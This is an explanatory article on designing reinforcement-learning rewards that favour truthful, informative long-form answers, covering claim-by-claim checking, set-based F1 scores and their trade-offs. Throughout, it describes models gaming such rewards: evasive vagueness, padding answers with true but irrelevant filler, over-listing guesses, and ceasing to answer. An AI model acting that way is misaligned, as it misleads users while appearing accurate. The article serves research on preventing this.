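# Rewarding truthful answers to questions with many correct or partly correct answers

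## What makes an open-ended factual answer hard to score

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Developers then train the model further to make its answers more useful and more often true. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn higher rewards more likely.

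Rewarding truthful answers is simplest when a question has one answer to check, as an arithmetic problem does. A request for a summary, an explanation, a list or a biography has many acceptable answers, and most of what a model writes in reply is partly right. How to reward truth in such answers is an open research problem.

### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model under training the policy, and they call whatever computes the reward the grader (papers also use "verifier" and "judge"). A common recipe, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model to do mathematics. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that work. The grader gives each one a reward, and the training program compares that reward with the group's average:

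advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of the words in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative one. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Training therefore reinforces any answer that scores better than the policy's average attempt at the same question, even if the answer is bad.

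Left alone, this process can carry a model a long way from where it started, sometimes into odd or useless text. The usual brake is the KL penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model, and charge the policy for differing from it:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. A larger β penalizes the policy more heavily for drifting from the reference model.

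Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the policy that maximises this objective. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β). If two answers' rewards differ by 0.2 and β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds of the better-rewarded answer against the other are e⁵, or about 150, times higher at the optimum than under the reference model. This figure is only a rough guide to scale, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and real training runs stop well short of the optimum. Still, it shows how a small fault in a reward can matter, since training can turn a slight preference for the wrong kind of answer into a consistent one. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the thing its designers wanted to measure stays the same or gets worse.

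Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert says this is partly because their rewards check mathematics and code, and are hard to game. Rewards for long factual answers are easier to game, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which both train on such answers, keep the penalty.

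### Where exact matching stops working

Lambert illustrates the difficulty with two questions. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from its answer and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached its answer. To score an explanation of opportunity cost, the grader has to judge clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness without a definitive answer to compare it against.

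A biography is hard to score by comparing it with a reference text. Two good biographies of the same person may have no sentences in common, and one that follows the reference almost word for word may still get the year of death wrong.

The evidence is discouraging for developers who hope that training only on questions with checkable answers will also improve open-ended answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers to open-ended requests. Models trained with an answer-checking verifier scored 29.9 after training on mathematics questions and 35.1 after training on questions from the web. A model trained on 46 times as many web questions did no better. Replacing the verifier with a reward model, which scores the overall quality of a response, raised the web result to 47.8.

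That benchmark measures preference more than truth. To measure truth, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on six sets of questions that call for long answers. On average, DeepSeek-R1's rate of false statements was 10 percentage points higher than that of the comparable model DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than that of Qwen-2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy, though other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

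### Three ways to be neither simply right nor simply wrong

Some questions are set-valued, meaning they have several right answers. A good reply to "Which countries border Switzerland?" lists all five, while any one of them answers "Name a country that borders Switzerland". Matching answers against a reference list can still work if someone can write out the whole set in advance, which is easy for Switzerland's neighbours and much harder for, say, the causes of the First World War.

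Other answers are right in part or to a degree. A passer-by who directs you to the station may get three turns right and the fourth wrong. Correct answers can also differ greatly in how informative they are. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of where Barack Obama was born, to which "the United States", "Honolulu" and the name of the hospital are all correct answers. The problem also arises outside factual questions. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications, where many different programs can satisfy a request and a given program may satisfy only some of it.

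Partly correct answers can also be ranked. Under a grading prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), adding a correct, requested fact improves an incomplete answer, and stating a falsehood is worse than leaving the fact out. Each fact can therefore be right, missing or wrong, from best to worst. Much of the disagreement among reward designers is about how far apart to score these outcomes.

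Some questions are underdetermined because the question or the evidence does not fix one answer. "When does the library close?" can't be answered without knowing the day, and two respectable reference books may give different birth years for the same composer. The best reply asks which day or reports both years, but a grader that checks against a single stored answer may well mark it wrong.

A request for a biography can raise all of these difficulties at once. Many different selections of facts would be acceptable, a single draft can contain both true and false claims, and the sources may conflict.

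### Claims, precision, coverage and entailment

Many graders of long answers first split the answer into claims, each a single statement that can be checked on its own. Sentences are too big to check this way. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

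Two ratios do most of the work from here on:

factual precision = claims in the answer that the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

coverage = needed facts that the answer contains ÷ all facts a good answer should contain

Precision depends on the choice of evidence. Min and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia, on the stated assumptions that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are tolerable for biographies but fail for underdetermined questions.

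Coverage (many papers call it recall) is the harder ratio to compute because someone must first decide which facts belong in the answer. Li and colleagues treat that set of facts as latent, meaning nobody observes it directly, so any grader that measures coverage needs a stand-in for it.

An answer can have high precision and still be poor. For example, Min and colleagues include a short biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but doesn't explain how she returned to the succession and became queen.

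A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. "She was born in 1931" entails "she was born in the 1930s", but not the other way around. The more a claim rules out, the more specific it is, so the first claim is more specific than the second. An answer contains a needed fact if it entails that fact, so an answer that gives only the decade does not contain the year.

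One piece of elementary probability follows, and it causes a good deal of trouble. If claim A entails claim B, then B is true in every case where A is true, and perhaps in others, so

probability that B is true ≥ probability that A is true

A specific claim is never more likely to be true than a vaguer claim that follows from it. A reward that depends only on truth can therefore never favour the specific claim over the vague one, and it will usually favour the vague one whenever the model is at all unsure of the details. This leads to evasive vagueness, where the model gives a less specific answer than its knowledge allows because a vague answer is safer under grading.

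### Why truth alone is too weak a target

Researchers had trouble scoring open-ended factual answers before they began using such scores as training rewards. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and it defines an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false. A true but irrelevant remark meets that definition, and so does "No comment", so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score.

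An answer can be true without telling the reader anything useful, so Lin and colleagues added a second score for informativeness, which measures whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They loosely compared the two scores to precision and recall. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. A human with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. The model therefore gave true but uninformative answers to 37% of the questions, compared with 7% for the human.

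Lin and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, but one of their results is still useful. Changing the instructions to GPT-3 changed its truth score considerably but hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative. If they had reported only the truth score, the change would have looked like progress.

Precision over claims also doesn't measure how much information an answer gives. Min and colleagues found that biographies by GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar factual precision, even though GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. Their score excludes abstention, or declining to answer, because it averages only over the questions a model answered.

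Vague answers are easier to handle when the questions are short. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test in which the grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its two main measures are correct answers as a share of all questions and as a share of those the model attempted. Marking answers only right or wrong would reward guessing. A version of the grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) also counts an answer as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim. This works when the question asks for one thing, but a vague statement in a biography, such as "she worked on several large structures", can still make a true factual claim, so the rule doesn't exclude it.

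### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks for a short biography of Agnes Tolland, an invented bridge engineer, and a good answer should contain these ten facts. She was born in Hull in 1931. She studied engineering at Leeds and began her career on railway viaducts. She designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge, which opened in 1968. She devised a damper that stops long bridge decks swaying in the wind, won her profession's gold medal in 1974, taught in Glasgow from 1980 and died in 2009.

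| Answer | A sentence from it | Claims | True claims | Needed facts it contains | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | "Tolland, born in Hull in 1931, designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge, which opened in 1971." | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Short | "Tolland was born in 1931 and designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Vague | "Tolland trained as an engineer, worked on several structures and had to solve practical problems." | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
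| Padded | "Tolland, born in 1931, designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge; the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937." | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The detailed answer covers all ten facts but gets the dates of the bridge and the medal wrong. Most readers would probably still choose it, but it has the lowest precision of the four, behind an answer that would fit almost any engineer. If these four answers were a sampled group and precision were the reward, only the detailed answer would score below the average, and training would make answers like it rarer.

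Coverage ranks the detailed answer first but doesn't penalize its errors, so adding fifty falsehoods would leave its score at 0.8. The vague answer scores zero because its claims follow from the ten facts but don't entail any of them. A lenient grader might accept "trained as an engineer" as a match for the degree from Leeds, which would raise the score to 0.1.

The short and padded answers are harder to score because they tie on both measures. Ten of the padded answer's twelve claims are filler claims, true statements that do not help to answer the question, and they don't affect either ratio. Real training has produced this kind of answer. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

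Combining the two ratios would help, but someone would have to choose the weights. Whether six more true facts about Tolland make up for two wrong dates depends on who is asking and why. Most people would want different weights for a question about the dose of a medicine.

The next part covers the simpler case, where the correct answers form a known set and a reward can compare the answer with that set directly. For longer answers, there are five main views on what to reward. The first is to check each claim and reward the ones found to be correct. The second is to give no reward to an answer that contains any error. The third is to grade against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for that one question. The fourth is to test whether a trusted source entails the answer. The fifth is to reward a less specific answer when the model is unsure of the details. Three disputes concern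 more than one of these views: whether rewarding accuracy makes models evasive, whether a better grader is enough to stop models from gaming rubrics, and whether reported gains persist when other researchers test them.

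## Rewarding lists and ambiguous questions by the set of correct answers

When the correct answers to a question are short and form a known set, a grader can compare the model's answers with that set. Precision and coverage still apply, but the grader counts whole answers instead of claims. Set precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Set recall, the usual name for coverage here, is the share of the correct answers that the model gave.

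A reward has to be one number, and the usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × right answers given ÷ (answers given + right answers that exist)

Suppose a model names France, Germany, Italy and Spain as Switzerland's neighbours. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5 and its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. A model that named forty countries, including all five neighbours, would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.22.

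F1 suits tasks where a text determines the full set of correct answers. *Agents-K1* (2026), for instance, trains a model to extract lists of entities and relations. Up to 0.7 of the reward is F1 over the set, and the remaining 0.3 is for correct formatting.

### Partial credit for words

Many developers of search agents, models that look things up before they answer, apply the same formula to the words of a single answer. *ZeroSearch* (2025) adopted this word-overlap F1 after a reward for exact matches had led its model to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. (The check was presumably loose, since a strict exact match would fail such answers.) Word overlap is a crude measure that gives "Michelle Obama" a score of 0.5 when the stored answer is "Barack Obama". *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses word-overlap F1 because its questions have short answers, and notes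 that long answers may need something more sophisticated.

The evidence on whether word overlap trains better models is mixed. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that training a 7-billion-parameter model with word-overlap F1 as the reward made training collapse. The model increasingly gave no final answer, since a missing answer and a wrong one both scored zero. It matched the stored answer on 39.1% of test questions, compared with 42.2% for a model trained on exact match. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for failing to search and 0.1 for failing to answer stopped the collapse and raised the F1-trained model's result to 42.9%.

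Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, got the opposite ranking with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. At the same point in training, exact match did worst in all three repetitions, averaging 27.1% against 30.5% for word overlap. They suspect that a small model is so rarely right that exact match gives every answer in a group zero, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, but they didn't record the data needed to test this. Their word-overlap runs never collapsed, and nobody knows what triggers the collapse.

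### Rewarding every right answer

Partial credit for words does nothing for a model that gives a different right answer from the stored one. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²SEARCH*, tackle that problem with a reward that compares whole answers:

- 0 if the output breaks the required format
- 0.1 if the format is right but no answer matches
- 1 − α(1 − F1) if at least one answer matches

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much reward an imperfect list loses. Any list containing a right answer earns at least 1 − α.

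This reward needs questions with more than one stored answer, but most datasets store only one per question. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for alternatives to the stored answers of 49,938 questions. Five existing search models attempted each question 16 times. The researchers removed answers that meant the same as the stored one, and ignored a model's attempts at any question where it never found the stored answer. Four other language models then judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each remaining candidate, and a candidate needed three of the four votes to pass. Human checkers agreed with 96 of 100 sampled candidates that passed. Finally, the researchers merged synonyms. They found alternatives for 19% of all the questions and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts.

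Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the alternative answers by training a second model on the same questions with only the original answers. Average F1 was 48.4% with the alternatives and 44.4% without them on four sets of multi-step questions, and 55.0% and 52.6% on four sets of simpler questions. The gains are modest, but most of these test sets list only one answer per question, so the model trained on alternatives lost precision whenever it added a correct but unlisted answer. That model gave 1.51 answers per question on average, and a single answer to about three quarters of the questions.

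### When a longer list pays

When a reward scores sets of answers, the model must also choose how many answers to offer. If a question has one right answer and the model's best guess is right half the time, a single guess earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 on average. A list of five answers that is certain to include the right one has a precision of 1/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

| Strategy | Reward at α = 0.2 | Reward at α = 0.4 | Reward at α = 0.8 |
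|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, right half the time | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Five answers, one of them right | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Listing more answers is the better strategy until α passes about 0.68, when giving fewer becomes better. Training runs were consistent with this: the model soon learned to list many answers with α at 0.2 and settled on almost exactly one with α at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4, where the number of answers stayed moderate.

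By the arithmetic above, the list should still have won at α = 0.4. It probably didn't because a model rarely has five candidates that are certain to include the answer. More realistically, the model has a first guess with a 50% chance of being right and must choose whether to add a second. Adding it raises the expected reward if the second guess's chance of being right is above roughly 4% at α = 0.2, 9% at α = 0.4 and 21% at α = 0.8. So even the chosen setting rewards the model for adding some fairly unlikely answers.

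Plain F1 has the same weakness in a milder form. If one of five candidates is right and the model can't tell which, a single guess scores 0.2 on average, while listing all five scores 0.33. F1 doesn't distinguish a list that means "all of these are right" from one that means "one of these is right, and I don't know which", but a reader needs to know which is meant.

### Fixing the number of answers

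Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, take the choice of length away from the model. The prompt asks for exactly K different answers, and the reward is the number of them that belong to the set of N valid answers. If K and N are both 1, this is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Otherwise there are three cases:

- **One valid answer, several allowed.** The model earns 1 if any of its answers is right, so it does best by spreading its guesses over the likeliest candidates.
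- **Several valid answers, and no more allowed than are valid.** Every place on the list can hold a right answer, and the model does best by filling each with a different one.
- **Several valid answers, and at least as many allowed.** The best list contains the whole valid set. Any places left over hold wrong answers, which cost nothing.

Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three answers at once and compared it with a conventionally trained model sampled three times. When diagnosing medical conditions from symptoms, where several conditions may be plausible, the new model averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for the conventional model, and wrote little more than half as much text. In a second test, each question had one stored answer, but the researchers removed some or all of the passages needed to answer it. The new model scored 0.27 and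 the conventional model 0.17. Some of these gains came from the prompt, since asking the conventional model for three answers at once raised its scores to 0.67 and 0.23.

In the medical test, training for breadth made the first answer on the list less accurate. It was right 42% of the time, against 50% for the conventionally trained model. In a programming test, the first answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%, and the number of correct programs per set rose from 0.98 to 1.35. The count of distinct programs overstates their variety, though. In an example that Puri and colleagues print, two of the three programs counted as different use the same method and differ only in how they store intermediate values.

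They also trained a version that gives a probability for each answer and loses reward for the squared error of those probabilities. In principle, a reader can tell from the probabilities what kind of list it is. This worked well on the diagnoses, where the stated confidence in the first answer was off by about 1 percentage point on average. On the questions with missing passages, the three probabilities tended to add up to 1, even though the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time.

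### Questions that leave something out

Some questions have several answers because the person asking has left out a detail. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model can answer for one film without saying which, answer for one and say which, give both films with their actors, or ask which film the person means.

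Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to give each interpretation of a request along with its answer. Their reward is recall if the question has several stored answers and precision if it has one. The grader pairs each answer with at most one stored answer, so repeating a right answer earns no extra reward.

The table scores the four replies under three rewards, assuming that the grader extracts the actors' names and ignores the rest.

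| Reply | Exact match, only Holloway stored | Zhang and colleagues, both stored, α = 0.4 | Saparina and Lapata, both stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| "In the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway" | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Both films, each with its actor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Which film do you mean?" | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Exact match favours silently choosing the most common reading, while the two set rewards favour listing the readings. None of the three adds reward for stating an assumption, although that is the only difference for the reader between the first two replies. All three also score a sensible clarifying question as a failure.

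Current models behave much as one would expect from such rewards. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once with the main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time on the incomplete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Of the attempted answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. The models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete.

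The figure of 27 comes from a search for particular phrases, so it may miss some caveats, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged others. Sadi and colleagues didn't examine how developers had trained these models, so the result can't show that rewards caused the behaviour. But it shows that a reader usually can't tell from the wording that the model has guessed what the question was about.

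Listing the readings would solve that if models could learn when to stop. Saparina and Lapata tested their 4-billion-parameter model on ambiguous questions about a passage, and it gave every stored answer 61.0% of the time, up from 45.5% before training. On unambiguous questions, its precision was 40.7%, compared with 40.6% before training, so the precision reward had not stopped the model from inventing extra readings. One possible reason is that the training mix contained three ambiguous questions for each unambiguous one, and extra answers to the ambiguous ones were not penalized. Another is that the grader relied on word overlap. When the same method trained a model to write database queries, which a program can run and compare, precision on unambiguous requests rose from 18.8% to 74.7%.

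Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, listing too many readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That seems right for a request to delete files, but less so for a low-stakes question, such as one about a cartoon snake.

Asking a clarifying question is harder to reward because the benefit comes only after the person replies. Suppose two readings are equally likely and the model can answer either correctly. Choosing one satisfies the person half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Asking first and then answering earns 1 minus a penalty the designer sets for the interruption, so asking earns more if the penalty is below 0.5. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models on conversations with other models to handle uncertainty according to penalties of this kind. Saparina and Lapata report that listing readings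 gave answers closer to the stored ones than an earlier method based on asking (83.0 against 75.1 on a similarity scale), but the two methods used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show which behaviour is better.

The right behaviour also depends on what the model knows. Tang and colleagues distinguish the valid answers to a question from the ones the model can supply. They propose that a model should abstain if it can supply no valid answer, give the answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has several. To estimate how many it has, they have the model propose answers, write a more precise question for each, and answer those questions from scratch. They count an answer if the model reliably gives it again. Rewards based on recall don't account for which answers the model can supply. If the stored set includes Johansson but the model has never come across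 the 2016 film, the reward still encourages it to guess a second name.

### When the sources disagree

Sometimes the question is clear but the evidence conflicts, as when two reference books give different birth years for a composer. If the stored set contained both years, "1810 and 1811" would get a perfect F1 score, even though the composer can't have been born in both. A good answer attributes each year to the book that gives it, so the grader has to check those attributions.

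*EviBench* (2026), which deals with product descriptions, rewards a model partly for F1 over the sources it cites and partly for naming the two sources that conflict. The model should abstain if nothing resolves the conflict. One cap limits its reward if it answers anyway, and another limits its reward if it abstains when the evidence is good enough.

Other graders directly judge how an answer handles conflicting sources. A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) checks for "source blending", where an answer merges contradictory sources into one conclusion without mentioning the contradiction. It doesn't treat two sources as conflicting just because one is more detailed. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has a judge assess whether an answer handles a given type of conflict appropriately, regardless of whether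 the facts are right. Such a score needs a separate accuracy check, since an answer can report a disagreement well and still get both positions wrong.

Reporting both sides isn't always correct, either. In one test in *ConflictScore* (2026), the model reads documents that may conflict, then has to pick one of two answers to a question from TruthfulQA, the collection of popular misconceptions, with instructions to prefer reliable sources over the majority. That makes sense for a misconception, because giving both sides equal space would mislead. Disagreements among experts fall between the misconception and the composer's birth year, and a set reward can handle them only after someone decides which positions belong in the set.

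### Right answers missing from the list

All of these rewards rely on the stored set being complete, and it often isn't. Zhang and colleagues applied their search to seven standard tests and found that the stored answers omitted valid ones for between 7.0% (TriviaQA) and 19.7% (MuSiQue) of questions. If the grader has only Holloway's name and α is 0.4, a model that gives both actors earns 0.87, one that gives only Holloway earns 1, and one that gives only Johansson earns 0.1. Training on this question would teach the model to leave out a correct answer.

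Human annotation doesn't reliably fix this. Tang and colleagues found that the answer lists in AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with human-written answers, are often incomplete or contain errors, so they built a cleaner set of 100 questions by hand. Asked to list all plausible answers, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 47% on AmbigQA and 68% on the cleaner set. The questions in the two sets are not identical, so better lists may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough that small differences on the original test are hard to trust.

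Searching for alternatives automatically is cheaper than having people list them, and the four-point gain on multi-step questions is good evidence that it helps. It also worked about as well as human lists on AmbigQA. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained with their automatically found alternatives had an F1 of 48.1% there, compared with 47.5% for one they trained on AmbigQA's human-written answers.

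The search still misses many valid answers, either because none of the five search models produced them or because the voting rule discarded them. About 57,000 candidates had at least one vote, and human checkers accepted 64% of a sample of these, which suggests that about 36,000 were valid. About 19,500 had three votes, and at 96% agreement, nearly 19,000 of those would be valid. Requiring three votes therefore discarded about half of the valid candidates. A looser rule would have kept more of them but added thousands of false answers to the lists, and training would then have rewarded the model for repeating those.

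Matching answers by meaning instead of spelling helps with synonyms, but not with correct answers missing from the stored list. To credit those, the grader would have to check each answer against evidence during training, as the four voting models did when the lists were built. Precision would then no longer depend on a stored list, but recall still would, because checking the answers given doesn't show how many correct ones are missing.

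## Checking an answer claim by claim

A grader can check the claims in a biography one by one and base the reward on the share that are correct. Looking up these claims is usually possible, even though nobody can list in advance every statement that a good biography might contain.

### The case for partial credit

Min and colleagues give an example of two biographies, one with two thirds of its claims supported by Wikipedia and the other with a tenth. A rule that requires support for every claim gives both a score of zero, even though the first is far more accurate. This matters even more in training, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. If four biographies each contain a mistake, an all-or-nothing reward gives all of them zero. Rewarding each one by the fraction of its claims that are supported, such as 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, would still let GRPO reinforce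 the more accurate attempts.

Claim checking also lets developers train on questions that have no reference answer, because the grader needs only the question, the answer being graded and a source to search. Chen and colleagues had a language model write their 7,000 training questions, on subjects such as how anti-reflective coatings work.

A list of failed claims also helps people correct an answer by showing where it went wrong. GRPO training discards most of this information because it reduces the list to one number and applies that number to every word of the answer. Li and colleagues name the lack of finer feedback as a limitation of their method.

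### From text to score

Most graders of this kind follow the same five steps. Suppose an answer is "Tolland was born in Hull in 1931 and designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge. It opened in 1971."

1. Split the text into claims, such as "Tolland was born in Hull" and "It opened in 1971".
2. Make each claim stand alone. "It opened in 1971" becomes "The Skerry Sound suspension bridge opened in 1971", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful.
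3. Retrieve evidence for each claim from an encyclopedia or a search engine.
4. Have a language model read each claim beside its evidence and label it supported or unsupported.
5. Combine the labels into a score.

FActScore, developed by Min and colleagues, uses a language model to split each sentence into claims, checks them against Wikipedia and reports plain precision. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, and the automatic version estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. FActScore has no real equivalent of the second step, so it can produce claims like "His notable film credits include The Game", which don't identify the person.

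SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that the relevance check also discarded claims worth checking, and that processing 100 claims took 35 minutes. SAFE still extracted every claim it could, including "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place".

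VeriScore, their replacement, combines the first two steps. The splitter receives up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning single events or states with the details needed to identify them, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. In 360 comparisons of the two methods' lists of claims, three human raters preferred SAFE's only 26 times. Later splitters also use context, though sometimes sparingly. For example, a prompt in *TriQua* (2026) lets the splitter add details from the question only when the answer is a phrase too short to state a fact by itself.

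VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or leave it unsettled, so an unsupported claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore combines the last two groups because contradictions were so rare. A reward built on these labels therefore treats a true but obscure claim like an invented one, and it favours true claims that are easy to find online.

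### How many facts are enough?

Precision alone gives a perfect score to an answer with one safe claim. SAFE's remedy, which VeriScore adopted, was to compare the number of supported claims with a target, K:

recall at K = the smaller of (supported claims ÷ K) and 1

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall, like the F1 used for lists, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero. K stands in for the unknown number of facts that a good answer should contain. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to a given set of questions. Adding models that make many claims to the comparison can therefore raise K and lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, while Li and colleagues fix K at 32 or 64 depending on the test. Chen and colleagues call the constant "semi-arbitrary"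 and report the number of supported claims instead.

The choice can change which answer wins. Here are the four answers about Agnes Tolland, the invented engineer, under three values of K:

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | F1@6 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Vague | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
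| Padded | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The vague answer scores higher than the detailed one when K is 6, but lower when K is 10 or 20. The detailed answer never scores higher than the padded one at any K in the table, because K concerns only the number of true claims, not whether the reader needs them. A true claim about when the Golden Gate Bridge opened counts as much as one about Tolland's own bridge.

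### A reward with a check on relevance

Chen and colleagues built their reward for long answers around this problem. They first had to make VeriScore fast enough to run on every answer during training. By processing all the sentences and claims in parallel, they cut the average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Their reward is

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the reference model's, otherwise 0)

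where F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. For the relevance term, the original model, here serving as the reference, writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two is better.

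Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero but also penalizes very short answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, an answer with two scores 0.67, and an answer with thirty scores 0.97.

The table below gives scores for the Tolland answers with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, a combination that Chen and colleagues tested. The scores are based on natural logarithms and the assumption that the detailed answer is the only one the judge prefers to the reference model's answer.

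| Answer | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Short | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Vague | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Padded | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.95 |

The padded answer scores highest on both precision and detail. Only the relevance term can put the detailed answer ahead, and its weight of μ = 0.1 is too small. That weight makes up for a gap of roughly ten percentage points in precision, but the gap here is about twenty, so μ would need to be about 0.2. Real attempts at the same question may well score closer together than these four, in which case a small bonus could decide between them.

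### What the training achieved

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on six sets of questions. They first fine-tuned it on some of its own most accurate answers, then applied reinforcement learning. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Test | Precision before → after (%) | Supported claims before → after | Win rate (%) |
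|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Reported average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |

Precision rose by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of supported claims by 23%. (The six "before" figures for supported claims average 24.1, which would make that gain about 20%.) The gain in precision was large on every test, but the number of supported claims barely rose on LongFact and FAVA and more than doubled on Factory-Hard. Factory-Hard was also the only test where the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not.

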